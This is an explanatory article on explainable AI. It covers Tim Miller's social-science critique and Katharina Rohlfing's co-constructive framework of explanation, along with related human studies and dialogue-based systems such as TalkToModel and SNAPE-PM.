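# Katharina Rohlfing's interactive explanation program and the social-science critique of explainable AI

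## What technical explanations of AI leave out, according to Tim Miller

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even their builders often cannot say why a model refused one loan application and accepted the next. XAI researchers try to explain such decisions to engineers looking for faults and to the people affected.

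Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn University in Germany, thinks most of this work starts from a mistaken idea of what explaining is. She told Nienhaus, in *Developing explanations together*, that current XAI treats explanation as one-way, with the machine explaining and the person listening. Rohlfing is spokesperson of TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld that began work in July 2021. The centre won around 14 million euros for a second phase from January 2026, according to Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*.

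In 2017, before Rohlfing's centre was founded, the computer scientist Tim Miller, then at the University of Melbourne, argued in two papers that explainable AI had neglected decades of research on how people explain things to each other.

### What technical XAI computes

Miller criticized technical XAI, the part of the field that computes explanations from a model without studying how the recipient understands them. Much of this work produces feature attributions, which are scores measuring how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published one such method, LIME, in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. Shapley values, also used for feature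 attribution, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one added.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, the average score is 60, and the bank lends at 50 or above. One applicant has a low income and high debts, and she scores 30. If the model knew only her income, its expected score would be 45; if it knew only her debts, 50. Taking income first, income costs her 15 points and debt another 15. Taking debt first, debt costs 10 and income 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income gets −17.5 and debt gets −12.5, and the two add up to the gap between her score and the average:

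30 = 60 − 17.5 − 12.5

With more features the calculation runs over every possible order, and the sum still comes out exactly. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and it gives no scores. For example, the bank would have lent to a loan applicant if her debts had been 4,000 euros lower.

These methods are still in common use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Research has partly shifted to studying the inside of neural networks. In the same team's count of recent conference papers, feature attribution came third, behind work on the concepts a network represents and work on its internal mechanisms.

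### Who the explanations are for

The subtitle of Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's *Explainable AI* (2017) comes from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, a book in which the software designer Alan Cooper argued that programmers design software for people like themselves. Miller and his co-authors thought AI researchers were doing the same, "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". The experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find helpful.

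Their evidence came from a reading list of 23 papers posted by the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The community had suggested the papers, so Miller and his co-authors did not choose them. They excluded one paper, a survey of psychological research, and scored the other 22, though they judged only 17 of these to be about explainable AI. A paper got 0 if it cited no social-science research on explanation, 1 if it cited some, and 2 if it also built on that research. They separately scored whether each paper's evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour.

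Of the 17 papers, eleven scored 0 for social science, four scored 1, one scored 2, and one was left undecided because Miller and his coauthors could not find a reference. Their text says four papers cited social science, but their table adds up to five. Three of the 17 papers had nothing to evaluate, and four of the remaining 14 had used human data. The paper-by-paper appendix shows, though Miller and his coauthors don't mention it, that none of the five papers citing social science was among the four that tested on people. Two of those five had nothing to test.

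Miller and colleagues call their review of twenty-two papers a light scan, and the sample is too small to prove much, though it does illustrate their point. They praise LIME even though it scored 0 for social science, because its inventors had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations.

Larger counts now support the same conclusion. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had carried one out, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the search would miss user studies that the title or abstract didn't describe in the expected words. Moshkovitz and colleagues arrived at 11% for 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning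 conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer fixed questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so 11% is a reasonable estimate for mainstream machine learning but probably too low for XAI as a whole. The same study found that 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output, so researchers checked explanations against the model far more often than they tested them with people.

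The absolute number of user studies has grown. Of the 82 papers in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 80 date from 2019 or later. Many studies are small. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. Some are also weak. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether people found a method explainable. Miller's paper is hard to credit with the growth, since only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh's team examined cited it, and five of those 11 had no human evaluation either.

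### Contrast, selection and probability

Miller sets out most of his critique in his other paper, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys over 200 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The journal version (Miller, 2019) appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*. Rohlfing uses the paper's vocabulary throughout her work. The explainer is the person or system that gives the explanation, and the explainee is the person it is meant for. The explanandum is what is to be explained, and the explanans is what the explainer says or shows to explain it. In the loan case, the bank's software is the explainer, the applicant is the explainee, the refusal is the explanandum, and the two attributions are the explanans.

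Miller distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which is finding the causes of an event. Explaining also requires selecting a few of those causes and communicating them to another person. In his view, existing XAI mostly does causal attribution, which is the easiest part for many systems because the causes are in a model that the software can inspect.

What should guide the picking? Miller's answer, and the finding he stresses most, is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else they had expected. Miller calls the event that occurred the fact and the expected alternative the foil. His running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods using this table:

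| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. It answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer omits the eyes, wings and stinger, which the user doesn't need. If the user asks instead why an image shows a fly and not a beetle, the useful answer is that flies have five eyes and beetles have two. The two animals don't differ in legs, stinger, compound eyes or wings, so a complete list of the features behind the label "fly" would make the relevant one harder to find.

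The loan attributions compare the applicant with the average because the method is built that way, but she may want a different comparison. She might ask why a colleague on the same salary got a loan and she didn't, or why the bank approved her own application last year but not this time. Both questions have a clear foil, and an attribution of −17.5 for income doesn't answer either one. A counterfactual explanation is better for the question of why the bank refused her instead of lending, since it shows what would have changed the decision.

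Experimental evidence supports the role of contrast. In a study Miller reports, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The describers listed more features, while the explainers concentrated on those that distinguished the categories. It is less certain that *every* why-question has a foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people sometimes ask just out of curiosity and then want a full causal explanation. It is also difficult for software to guess a foil that the explainee leaves unstated. Miller suggests assuming the normal case as a default, or inferring the foil from gaze and gesture.

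Contrast alone seldom narrows an explanation down enough. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the table's five columns, but the program mentioned only one. Miller's second finding is that explanations are selected. People expect one or two causes out of very many, and they favour causes that are abnormal, intentional or recent. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals explain it better because oxygen is present at every launch.

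One experiment in the survey is hard to reconcile with this. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender explanations that varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they covered). Completeness improved users' understanding of the system more than soundness did, and users liked correct but incomplete explanations least. Users who want to know how a system works in general may need more than the one or two causes that answer an everyday question.

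Miller's third finding is that probabilities matter less than causes. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. People also give little weight to likelihood when they judge an explanation. In slides for the US National Academies, Miller gives the example of a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. She may have stopped exercising (80% likely) and have both mononucleosis (50%) and a stomach virus (50%), or she may be pregnant (15%), which would explain all three symptoms. If the three separate causes are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, which is higher than the chance of pregnancy. In an earlier experiment with the same symptoms, participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation. When the psychologist Tania Lombrozo later gave participants in a similar experiment the frequencies of the diseases,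 the preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear.

One objection is that if people prefer simple explanations to probable ones, a designer might not want to copy that preference. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) asks whether an explanation system should "exploit human limitations or seek to protect us from them", and cites a finding that merely offering an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) adds that an explanation raises trust regardless of its quality.

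Miller acknowledges that people select explanations in a biased manner, but he says the role of these biases should depend on the explanation's goal. If the system should report the most likely causes, it can use simplicity and fit with prior beliefs to rank them. If it should build trust, these criteria may matter as much as likelihood or more. He even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to get people to act "in some positive way", and he notes that the explainer and explainee then want different things. This offers the loan applicant little reassurance, because the bank decides what counts as positive. Human preferences seem useful for deciding what to leave out of a true explanation, but they don't seem to justify giving a false one, and Miller's text allows both uses. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*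 (2017) proposes a more careful approach, which is to produce a full description, check it by measurement, and only then simplify it for a particular reader.

### Explanation as conversation

The fourth finding, that explanations are social, matters most for Rohlfing. Miller takes it mainly from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that people always explain something *to someone*, so explaining is subject to the ordinary rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had set out these rules as four maxims. Under quality, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under quantity, they should say as much as the exchange needs and no more. Under relation, they should be relevant, and under manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Miller thinks the maxims apply to a chart on a screen as much as to speech.

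A good explanation therefore depends on what the explainee already believes. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly already knew about George's character, and others about the circumstances of the fight. Participants cited whatever they thought their partner did not know. An attribution method, by contrast, gives a loan officer and a first-time borrower the same scores, whatever each already knows.

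Saying too much also does harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly study hours, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up study, participants learned that someone had picked the facts at random, and the effect disappeared. People had evidently assumed that whatever a speaker mentions must matter. A chart that scores thirty features encourages people to assume that all thirty matter.

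In Miller's invented dialogue, the user keeps asking questions after hearing about the spider's eight legs. She asks how the program knew there were eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to its training data. When she points out that an octopus also has eight, it replies that it only classifies arthropods. Attribution scores for the image might have answered her first question, but her later questions are about how the program counted the legs, how it was trained and what it is for. Each follows from the previous answer, so the software has to keep track of what it has already told her.

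Miller also discusses how such a dialogue should end. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer test the explainee before stopping, because people can believe they have understood when they have not. The explainee should be able to answer new questions, not just repeat what they heard. Walton added a rule for ending the dialogue for practical reasons, since a dissatisfied explainee could otherwise keep asking for explanations indefinitely. Even in such a dialogue, Miller describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge from explainer to explainee, whereas in Rohlfing's account the two build the explanation together.

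## How explainer and explainee build an explanation together in Rohlfing's framework

In 2021 Rohlfing and 19 co-authors published a framework that treats explaining as a social practice. They agreed with Miller that explanation happens in conversation and tried to describe what happens during that conversation. Their central term is co-construction, the process in which explainer and explainee work out together what to explain, how to explain it and what kind of understanding they want.

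### Three gaps in XAI

Rohlfing and her co-authors begin with the explainee, who has no active role in much of XAI. Researchers often treat an explanation as complete when it describes a system's internals accurately, regardless of who reads it. In doing so, they assume that people who have information will understand it and can then act on it.

Some explainable AI systems adapt explanations to the user by storing the person's role, expertise or personality and choosing an explanation to match. Rohlfing and her co-authors object that this profile is usually built before the conversation starts and doesn't account for how the person's understanding changes during it. For example, software that had classified a nurse as a medical expert would keep giving her expert explanations even after her questions showed that she was lost.

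Their last complaint is that XAI researchers usually assume they know the explanandum, the thing to be explained, in advance. In everyday conversation, people often find out what they don't understand only once someone starts explaining. Rohlfing and her co-authors give the example of a job seeker. A deep-learning system compares her with similar clients and recommends an unusual combination of further training. She may want the reasons, grounds for challenging the recommendation, or help with the next step. She may not know which at the start, and the system may not have that information either. This is the hardest of the three complaints for technical XAI to address, because a method such as Shapley values can't compute anything until someone has chosen the output to explain.

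### Monitoring and scaffolding

At any time t, the explainee has some conception of the explanandum, written C_EE[t] in the framework's notation. The explainer has her own conception, C_ER, and must infer the explainee's from signals such as questions, nods and puzzled looks. From these she forms M_ER(C_EE[t]), her model of the explainee's conception. That model is the core of the partner model, the explainer's changing estimate of what the explainee knows, needs and can take in.

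Monitoring means watching the partner for these signals. The explainer predicts how the explainee will react and compares the prediction with the actual reaction. TRR 318's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, adds that the explainee also monitors the explainer to gauge how much detail the explanation needs.

The explainer also has a goal, G_ER[t], which is what the explainee should come to understand. It will often be much less than the explainer knows. The difference between the goal and the explainer's model is

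Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t]))

and the explainer tries to reduce it by scaffolding, which is temporary help adjusted to what the partner can currently manage. The term comes from research on adults helping children with tasks. In one study that Rohlfing and her co-authors cite, parents made larger movements when a child's attention drifted from what they were showing. In their version the explainee can scaffold too, for instance by telling the explainer what she already knows. The goal has its own time index because it can change along the way.

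Nobody has said how to calculate Δ. Rohlfing and her co-authors list this as an open research question, along with which signals show that someone has understood. A simple count can still illustrate how the parts fit together. Suppose Δ is the number of items in the goal that the system hasn't yet marked as understood by the job seeker. She works in a warehouse, and the system recommends a course in health services and another in scheduling software. It starts with four items to explain: that it compared her with earlier clients, what she has in common with them, what jobs in health services involve, and how the two courses fit together.

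In the first turn, the system covers the comparison and the similarities. She answers that people with her background must have benefited from these courses, and the system counts both items as understood. In the second turn, it lists some jobs in health services, and she asks whether she would have to nurse patients. The system drops the list and describes one working day in a clinic's planning office, which she correctly restates in her own words. In the third turn, she says she can afford only one course. The system stops trying to explain how the courses fit together and adds two new items: which course is more useful alone, and what happens if she rejects the recommendation.

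| Moment | Items in the goal | Items credited to her | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the talk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After turn 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After turn 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After turn 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Δ goes up in the last turn because the goal has changed, even though she understands as much as before. A system with a fixed goal would have gone on to explain a plan she couldn't afford.

The count also shows a weakness in the formula, which is that Δ compares the goal with the explainer's model and never with C_EE[t]. If the job seeker took "earlier clients like you" to mean that the system had checked which employers were hiring, she has misunderstood the first item. The true gap is then 3, but the system keeps using 2. A test question of the kind Walton proposed might catch the mistake. Rohlfing and her co-authors allow such a test but don't require one.

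### Social roles and the five jobs of explaining

Rohlfing and her co-authors call this turn-by-turn exchange the microlevel. The macrolevel is what already exists when the conversation begins, such as social roles, the time and money available, people's reputations, and shared expectations of how explaining normally goes. For example, a job seeker may take a recommendation as an order if it comes from the office that pays her benefits, but as a tip if it comes from a phone app.

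Part of the macrolevel is a routine. Drawing on the linguist Miriam Morek, Rohlfing and her co-authors divide an explanation into five conversational "jobs", which the two partners carry out together:

1. establishing that the topic is relevant
2. settling the explanandum
3. setting out the procedural, conceptual or causal relations
4. closing the explanation
5. returning to ordinary talk

Technical XAI supplies material for the third job. A bank's page of attribution scores starts at that job. Someone else has already done the second, and the applicant can do the fourth only by closing the window.

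The formal model covers none of this, as Rohlfing and her co-authors admit. It's a serious omission, since the macrolevel affects the signals that the explainer has to interpret. A job seeker who is worried about her benefits may say she has understood when she hasn't, and her answer is the same as that of someone who has. Rohlfing and her co-authors do note that explainees come under pressure to show understanding. They think the pressure may be weaker with a machine, and cite a study in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

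### Agreement and disagreement with Miller

Much of the framework is compatible with Miller's findings. Like Miller, Rohlfing and her co-authors are interested in everyday explanations, think that a complete explanation is often not the best one, and insist that explainers adapt to what their listeners believe.

They disagree with him on two points. They find his idea of knowledge transfer too narrow, because transfer belongs to the third job and the other four also matter. His claim that people bring certain biases and social expectations to explanations also seems vague to them. They trace the expectations to social practices, arguing that people expect an explanation to go a certain way because they have taken part in so many. A designer should therefore study the setting in which people will ask for explanations, as well as their psychology.

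The dispute over transfer is smaller than it sounds. Rohlfing and her co-authors allow that explaining includes some transfer, and *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Rohlfing co-wrote, still describes understanding as a result of "successful knowledge transfer". In Miller's invented dialogue about the spider, the user's questions already grow out of the answers. The difference matters more for the explanandum. Miller's explainee already has a foil in mind, which good software might infer. The job seeker may not have a foil yet, so the software would have to help her find her question.

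### Evidence from people explaining to people

The strongest quantitative evidence on monitoring comes from a Lego experiment in Clark and Krych's (2004) *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*. One student, the director, told another, the builder, how to assemble ten models that only the director could see. In 28 pairs the two could talk freely, and in half of those the director could also see the builder's blocks. Another ten directors taped their instructions for builders to use later, pausing and rewinding as they liked. Rohlfing and her co-authors report as the main result that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors.

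The eightfold figure needs some care because the builders who worked from tapes lost the whole conversation, including the chance to ask questions. Pairs who could talk took roughly twice as long when the director could not see the blocks, but they made almost no errors either way, so talk was evidently enough to get the models right. Seeing each other's faces made no difference. When directors could see the blocks, builders held one up or poised it over a spot, and directors often changed their sentence halfway through in response. This is fairly encouraging for XAI, because a system without a camera could still monitor a good deal through language. What users do with an explanation might also be more informative than their facial expressions.

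Lego instructions are not quite explanations, and Rohlfing and her co-authors say that findings on conversation in general need to be tested on explanatory talk. For *Exploring Monological and Dialogical Phases in Naturally Occurring Explanations* (2022), Fisher, Lohmer, Rohlfing and colleagues recorded 11 consultations at a hospital in Bielefeld in which doctors explained a child's operation, mostly to the parents. They separated monological phases, in which one person speaks and the others at most say "mhm", from dialogical phases, in which people take turns. Dialogue made up 26.5% of the explaining on average, ranging from 9.2% to 42.3%, and monologue made up the rest.

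Every consultation opened with a monologue by the doctor, and then dialogues and monologues alternated. In a typical interactive XAI design, by contrast, the system gives the whole explanation before taking questions. In total, doctors started 75 of the 85 monologues, and parents or children started 52 of the 78 dialogues. In one conversation, a parent's question led directly to part of the explanation. The parent asked whether a colleague had already tried to set the child's broken bone, and the doctor confirmed this and explained why the attempt hadn't been enough.

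Fisher and her co-authors read these patterns as co-construction, and they count even a parent's "mhm" during a monologue as a sign of it. By that standard, almost any conversation would qualify. They also didn't measure whether the parents understood. The study took place in a single hospital where parents have to sign a consent form, so the pattern may partly reflect local procedure. The study does show that explainees step in and change what the doctor explains, and that it is quite normal for the doctor to do most of the talking.

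In *Navigating the dual nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from Paderborn and Bielefeld tested how far explainers adapt. They asked 72 people to explain the board game Quarto!, in which two players take turns placing a piece that their opponent has chosen. The explainees, who were working with the researchers, pretended not to know the game and showed interest either in its architecture (how something is built and works) or in its relevance (what it is for and why that matters). In Quarto!, architecture means the pieces and rules, and relevance is mostly strategy.

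When the explainee showed interest in relevance, its share of the talk rose from 28% to 40%. Explainers had noticed the interest, but architecture still took up 60% to 72% of the talk, depending on the condition. They also assumed an interest in architecture whether or not the explainee had shown any. Terfloth says in TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning* that explainers adapted when doing so was "consistent with their own explanatory plan". Explainers seem to update their partner models as the framework describes, but an accurate model changed only part of what they said. Because the explainees already knew the game, the experiment couldn't test whether adapting helped anyone learn it.

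### Knowing that and knowing how

To test that, the researchers needed a clearer account of what understanding is. Buschmeier and his co-authors distinguish two forms of understanding. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, including how or why, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a verse while a counter is above zero.

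A student with shallow comprehension knows that the verse repeats as long as the condition holds. With deep comprehension, she sees that each repetition lowers the counter that the condition checks, and perhaps also that the program will wrongly print "1 bottles". She can start the song at 77 with shallow enabledness, but needs deep enabledness to rearrange the program so that the last verse prints correctly. Buschmeier and his co-authors regard deep comprehension and deep enabledness as preconditions for agency, the ability to act on and with a technology.

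The distinction is useful for judging XAI. The loan applicant might comprehend that her debts counted against her and still not know whether to pay them off, appeal or try another bank. A study that only asked her to describe the model's reasoning would miss this.

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, measured both forms with Quarto!, this time using real learners. Five student assistants, whom the learners took for ordinary participants, explained the game, emphasising architecture, relevance, or the links between the two. The learners then took a test, and the researchers analysed the answers of 104 of them. The test measured comprehension with agree-or-disagree statements, and enabledness by showing learners pictures of six game situations and having them pick the right answer for each.

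The researchers had expected architecture to help comprehension and relevance to help enabledness, but the two groups did equally well on both. Learners who heard the linked explanation scored higher on enabledness than the other two groups combined (p = .030), but no higher on comprehension. The enabledness result is fragile, because the difference was not significant when all three groups were compared separately (p = .087). The combined comparison was also not significant when the analysis included two people the researchers had excluded for failing an attention check (p = .111). Answers to the six enabledness questions were also not very consistent, with a reliability of .49, when researchers usually want at least .7.

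Terfloth and his co-authors tentatively suggest that an AI system should explain what a decision means for the user and what she can do about it before showing feature weights. That may be good advice for the bank, but the experiment gives it little support. Among learners who heard linked explanations, how much the explainer talked about architecture at the start had no detectable relation to what they understood. The experiment also varied the content of the explanations, not how much the learner took part, so it doesn't test co-construction.

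Designers can use studies of people to choose behaviours to try in a machine, such as pausing for questions or changing course when the user looks lost, but these studies can't show that the behaviours will work there. Human habits are not always the best model, either. In the first Quarto! experiment, the explainers kept talking mostly about rules to people who were curious about strategy. The choice of explanandum limits the evidence further. Terfloth and his co-authors picked a board game partly to avoid artefacts that are hard to see into and explainers who are unsure of the facts, but anyone explaining a large AI system has to deal with both.

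### From the 2021 framework to social XAI

Rohlfing and others have since extended the framework into social XAI (sXAI), a broader approach in which XAI adapts to the user through interaction. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Shonan, Japan, and the participants' work has become an open-access book, as TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research* announced. In *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) aim to give researchers a systematic view of the social side of explanation and first ways to implement it. They define sXAI by three properties of social interaction: incrementality, multimodality and patternedness.

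The meeting report by Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, explains incrementality and multimodality. An incremental explanation grows step by step as each partner builds on what the other has just contributed. A multimodal explanation uses several channels, such as speech, gesture, gaze and pictures. A job seeker's puzzled look, for example, would count as a contribution if the system could detect it.

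Patternedness is the least obvious of the three. At the meeting, Anna-Lisa Vollmer of Bielefeld University illustrated it with the psychologist Jerome Bruner's observations of parents reading picture books to small children. The parent calls for attention, asks what the picture shows, supplies the name and responds to the child's attempt. Once the child knows the routine, only the name is left to learn. Similarly, a user who knew the usual pattern of an AI system's explanations could concentrate on the new information. Vollmer pointed out that robots that learn from people also follow fixed patterns, but developers design those in advance to suit the learning algorithm.

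Incrementality and multimodality mostly restate the microlevel of the 2021 framework, and patternedness brings in part of the macrolevel that the formula leaves out. TRR 318's second funding phase goes further in this direction by putting more weight on context. Computer scientists usually treat context as a collection of facts about the user and her surroundings that a system takes into account. Rohlfing and her co-authors criticized this idea in 2021. They argued that some context emerges during the talk, as the partners agree on what is relevant, and they knew of no computational approach that worked this way. The fact that the job seeker could pay for only one course, for example, became relevant in the third turn, when she mentioned it.

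## Systems that explain through dialogue, and what user studies found

In 2021, Rohlfing and her co-authors described what a good explainer does, but did not settle how a machine could do it. Researchers have tried at least three designs. Some systems answer a user's questions about a model, some keep an explicit estimate of what the user has understood, and some are general language models given instructions on how to explain.

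| Design | What the user puts in | What the system adapts | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | Questions about a model | Which analysis to run | Computed results in ready-written sentences |
| Partner modelling | Feedback clicks, typed questions, typing behaviour | Order, amount and wording, using stored estimates of the user | Sentences built from a database of facts |
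| Prompted language model | Chat messages | Potentially anything, without a separate record of the user | Free text |

### Asking a model questions

Dialogue-based XAI lets a user question a model's output over several turns. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example, TalkToModel, built for models that classify rows of a table. A language model translates each question into a small programming language whose commands select data, change a feature, make a prediction or compute an explanation.

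Suppose the loan applicant asks what would happen if her debts were 4,000 euros lower. TalkToModel would select her record, subtract 4,000 from her debts, run the bank's model again and put the result into a template. Slack and colleagues chose templates because free text might contain invented results. If she then asks about a higher income, the system can look up whose record the last question was about.

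TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method. It runs LIME with four different settings, along with a method based on Shapley values, and tests each result for faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the k features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves:

Fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features)|

Here x is the input and f(x) is the probability the model predicts. The system adds up these scores for every k from 1 to half the number of features, and normally uses the attribution with the highest total. If an attribution correctly identifies the important features, disturbing them should change the prediction a lot.

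Translating the question is harder. For questions reworded by crowd workers, the best translator produced exactly the right command 63.5% to 76.8% of the time, depending on the dataset. Because the software only allows commands that fit its grammar, a mistranslated question can still get a fluent answer to a different question. In the user study, however, Slack and colleagues counted only six messages out of more than 1,000 that the system failed to resolve.

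That study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard for a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning, and each answered five questions with each tool. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. Counting the questions they gave up on, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got all the questions it answered with TalkToModel right, compared with 62.5% of those it answered with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

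Among the healthcare workers, 73.3% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 53.8% of the machine-learning group. One person in that group preferred to "look at the data myself".

These are large differences, but the questions suited TalkToModel. Participants had to say, for example, whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, and they could type almost the same words into the system. Nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, both about the most important features for a single patient. People found information faster and more accurately with TalkToModel, but the study doesn't show that they could predict what the model would do next.

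Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested that in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024). Their model predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from features such as age and occupation. One group of participants got a written report with all the explanations. The other group got the same explanations by clicking prewritten questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. Afterwards, everyone had to predict the model's output for people they had seen at the start, this time without help.

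The groups started out similarly good at predicting the model, but the clicking group ended up better (p = .004). The reported test statistic implies that a random member of that group would outperform a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. However, the clicking group's members did not feel that they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their predictions.

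Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They removed, among others, anyone who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random feature they had added as an attention check. An attentive person could also fail that check because the explanations hadn't worked, so the study may have excluded some of the failures it was meant to count.

It is also unclear why clicking helped, because the clicking group both chose its own questions and got the material in small portions. The 15 participants who improved most asked about the effect of changing a single feature more often than the 15 who improved least. Both sets of 15 rated that type of explanation the least useful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to what teaches them.

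Both systems fit Rohlfing's view in that users choose what to ask and so have a say in what gets explained. But neither system estimates what users have understood. TalkToModel can look up which data and operations the last question involved, but not whether the user understood the answer. If the user misreads an answer, nothing in the system changes. A job seeker who doesn't yet know what to ask would also get little help in finding a question.

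Other systems have the same gaps. *Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of dialogue-based XAI from a search in February 2023. Few of the systems adapted to the individual user, and none could spot a false assumption in a question or check whether the conversation had reached its goal. The conversations often ended when the user lost interest. Only one of the 15 studies objectively measured whether explanations helped, in a game played with a robot, and it found no significant improvement. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 user studies of interactive explanations more generally, with more encouraging results. Interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved their joint performance with the AI system.

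### A system that estimates what its user understands

SNAPE-PM, developed at Bielefeld University within TRR 318, is much closer to Rohlfing's account of monitoring and scaffolding. It explains Quarto!, the board game used in Terfloth's experiments. In *SNAPE-PM* (2025), Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp tested the system on five simulated users and found that it explained differently to each. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a revised version and a study with people.

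SNAPE-PM stores the facts about the game in a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements, with an estimate of how well the user understands each one. If the system tells a user that her opponent picks the piece she must place, and she clicks the icon for negative feedback, it lowers the estimate for that fact. If she types a question instead, a language model first works out which fact she means.

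The system also updates its beliefs about four traits, each of which can be low, medium or high:

| Trait | Evidence | Effect on the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise with such games | Positive feedback | Experts get more comparisons with games like chess |
| Cognitive load, or demand on working memory | Typing speed and deletions, compared with the user's own average | A high load means less information at once |
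| Attentiveness | How often she gives feedback | Inattentive users get repetition before examples or comparisons |
| Cooperativeness | How often she types something | Silence from a cooperative user counts more readily as understanding |

A Bayesian network does the updating. For expertise E, the basic step after positive feedback is

P(E | positive) ∝ P(positive | E) × P(E)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the three levels of expertise start out equally likely, and the chance of positive feedback is 30% at the low level, 50% at the medium and 70% at the high. After one positive click, the probabilities of the three levels are 20%, 33% and 47%. The real network also carries probabilities over from earlier turns and links the traits, so that greater expertise, for example, makes a high cognitive load less likely.

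SNAPE-PM then chooses what to say and how to say it using a Markov decision process, which assigns rewards to actions and probabilities to the states they may lead to. The system builds a new decision process whenever its estimates change, and simulates how the dialogue might continue to find the best next step. It can introduce a fact, return to an earlier one or answer a question, and each option comes in several forms. After the user's negative click, it might rephrase the rule about choosing pieces, give an example, or point out that players of tic-tac-toe don't choose each other's pieces. If it estimated her cognitive load at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would offer two simple facts or one harder one.

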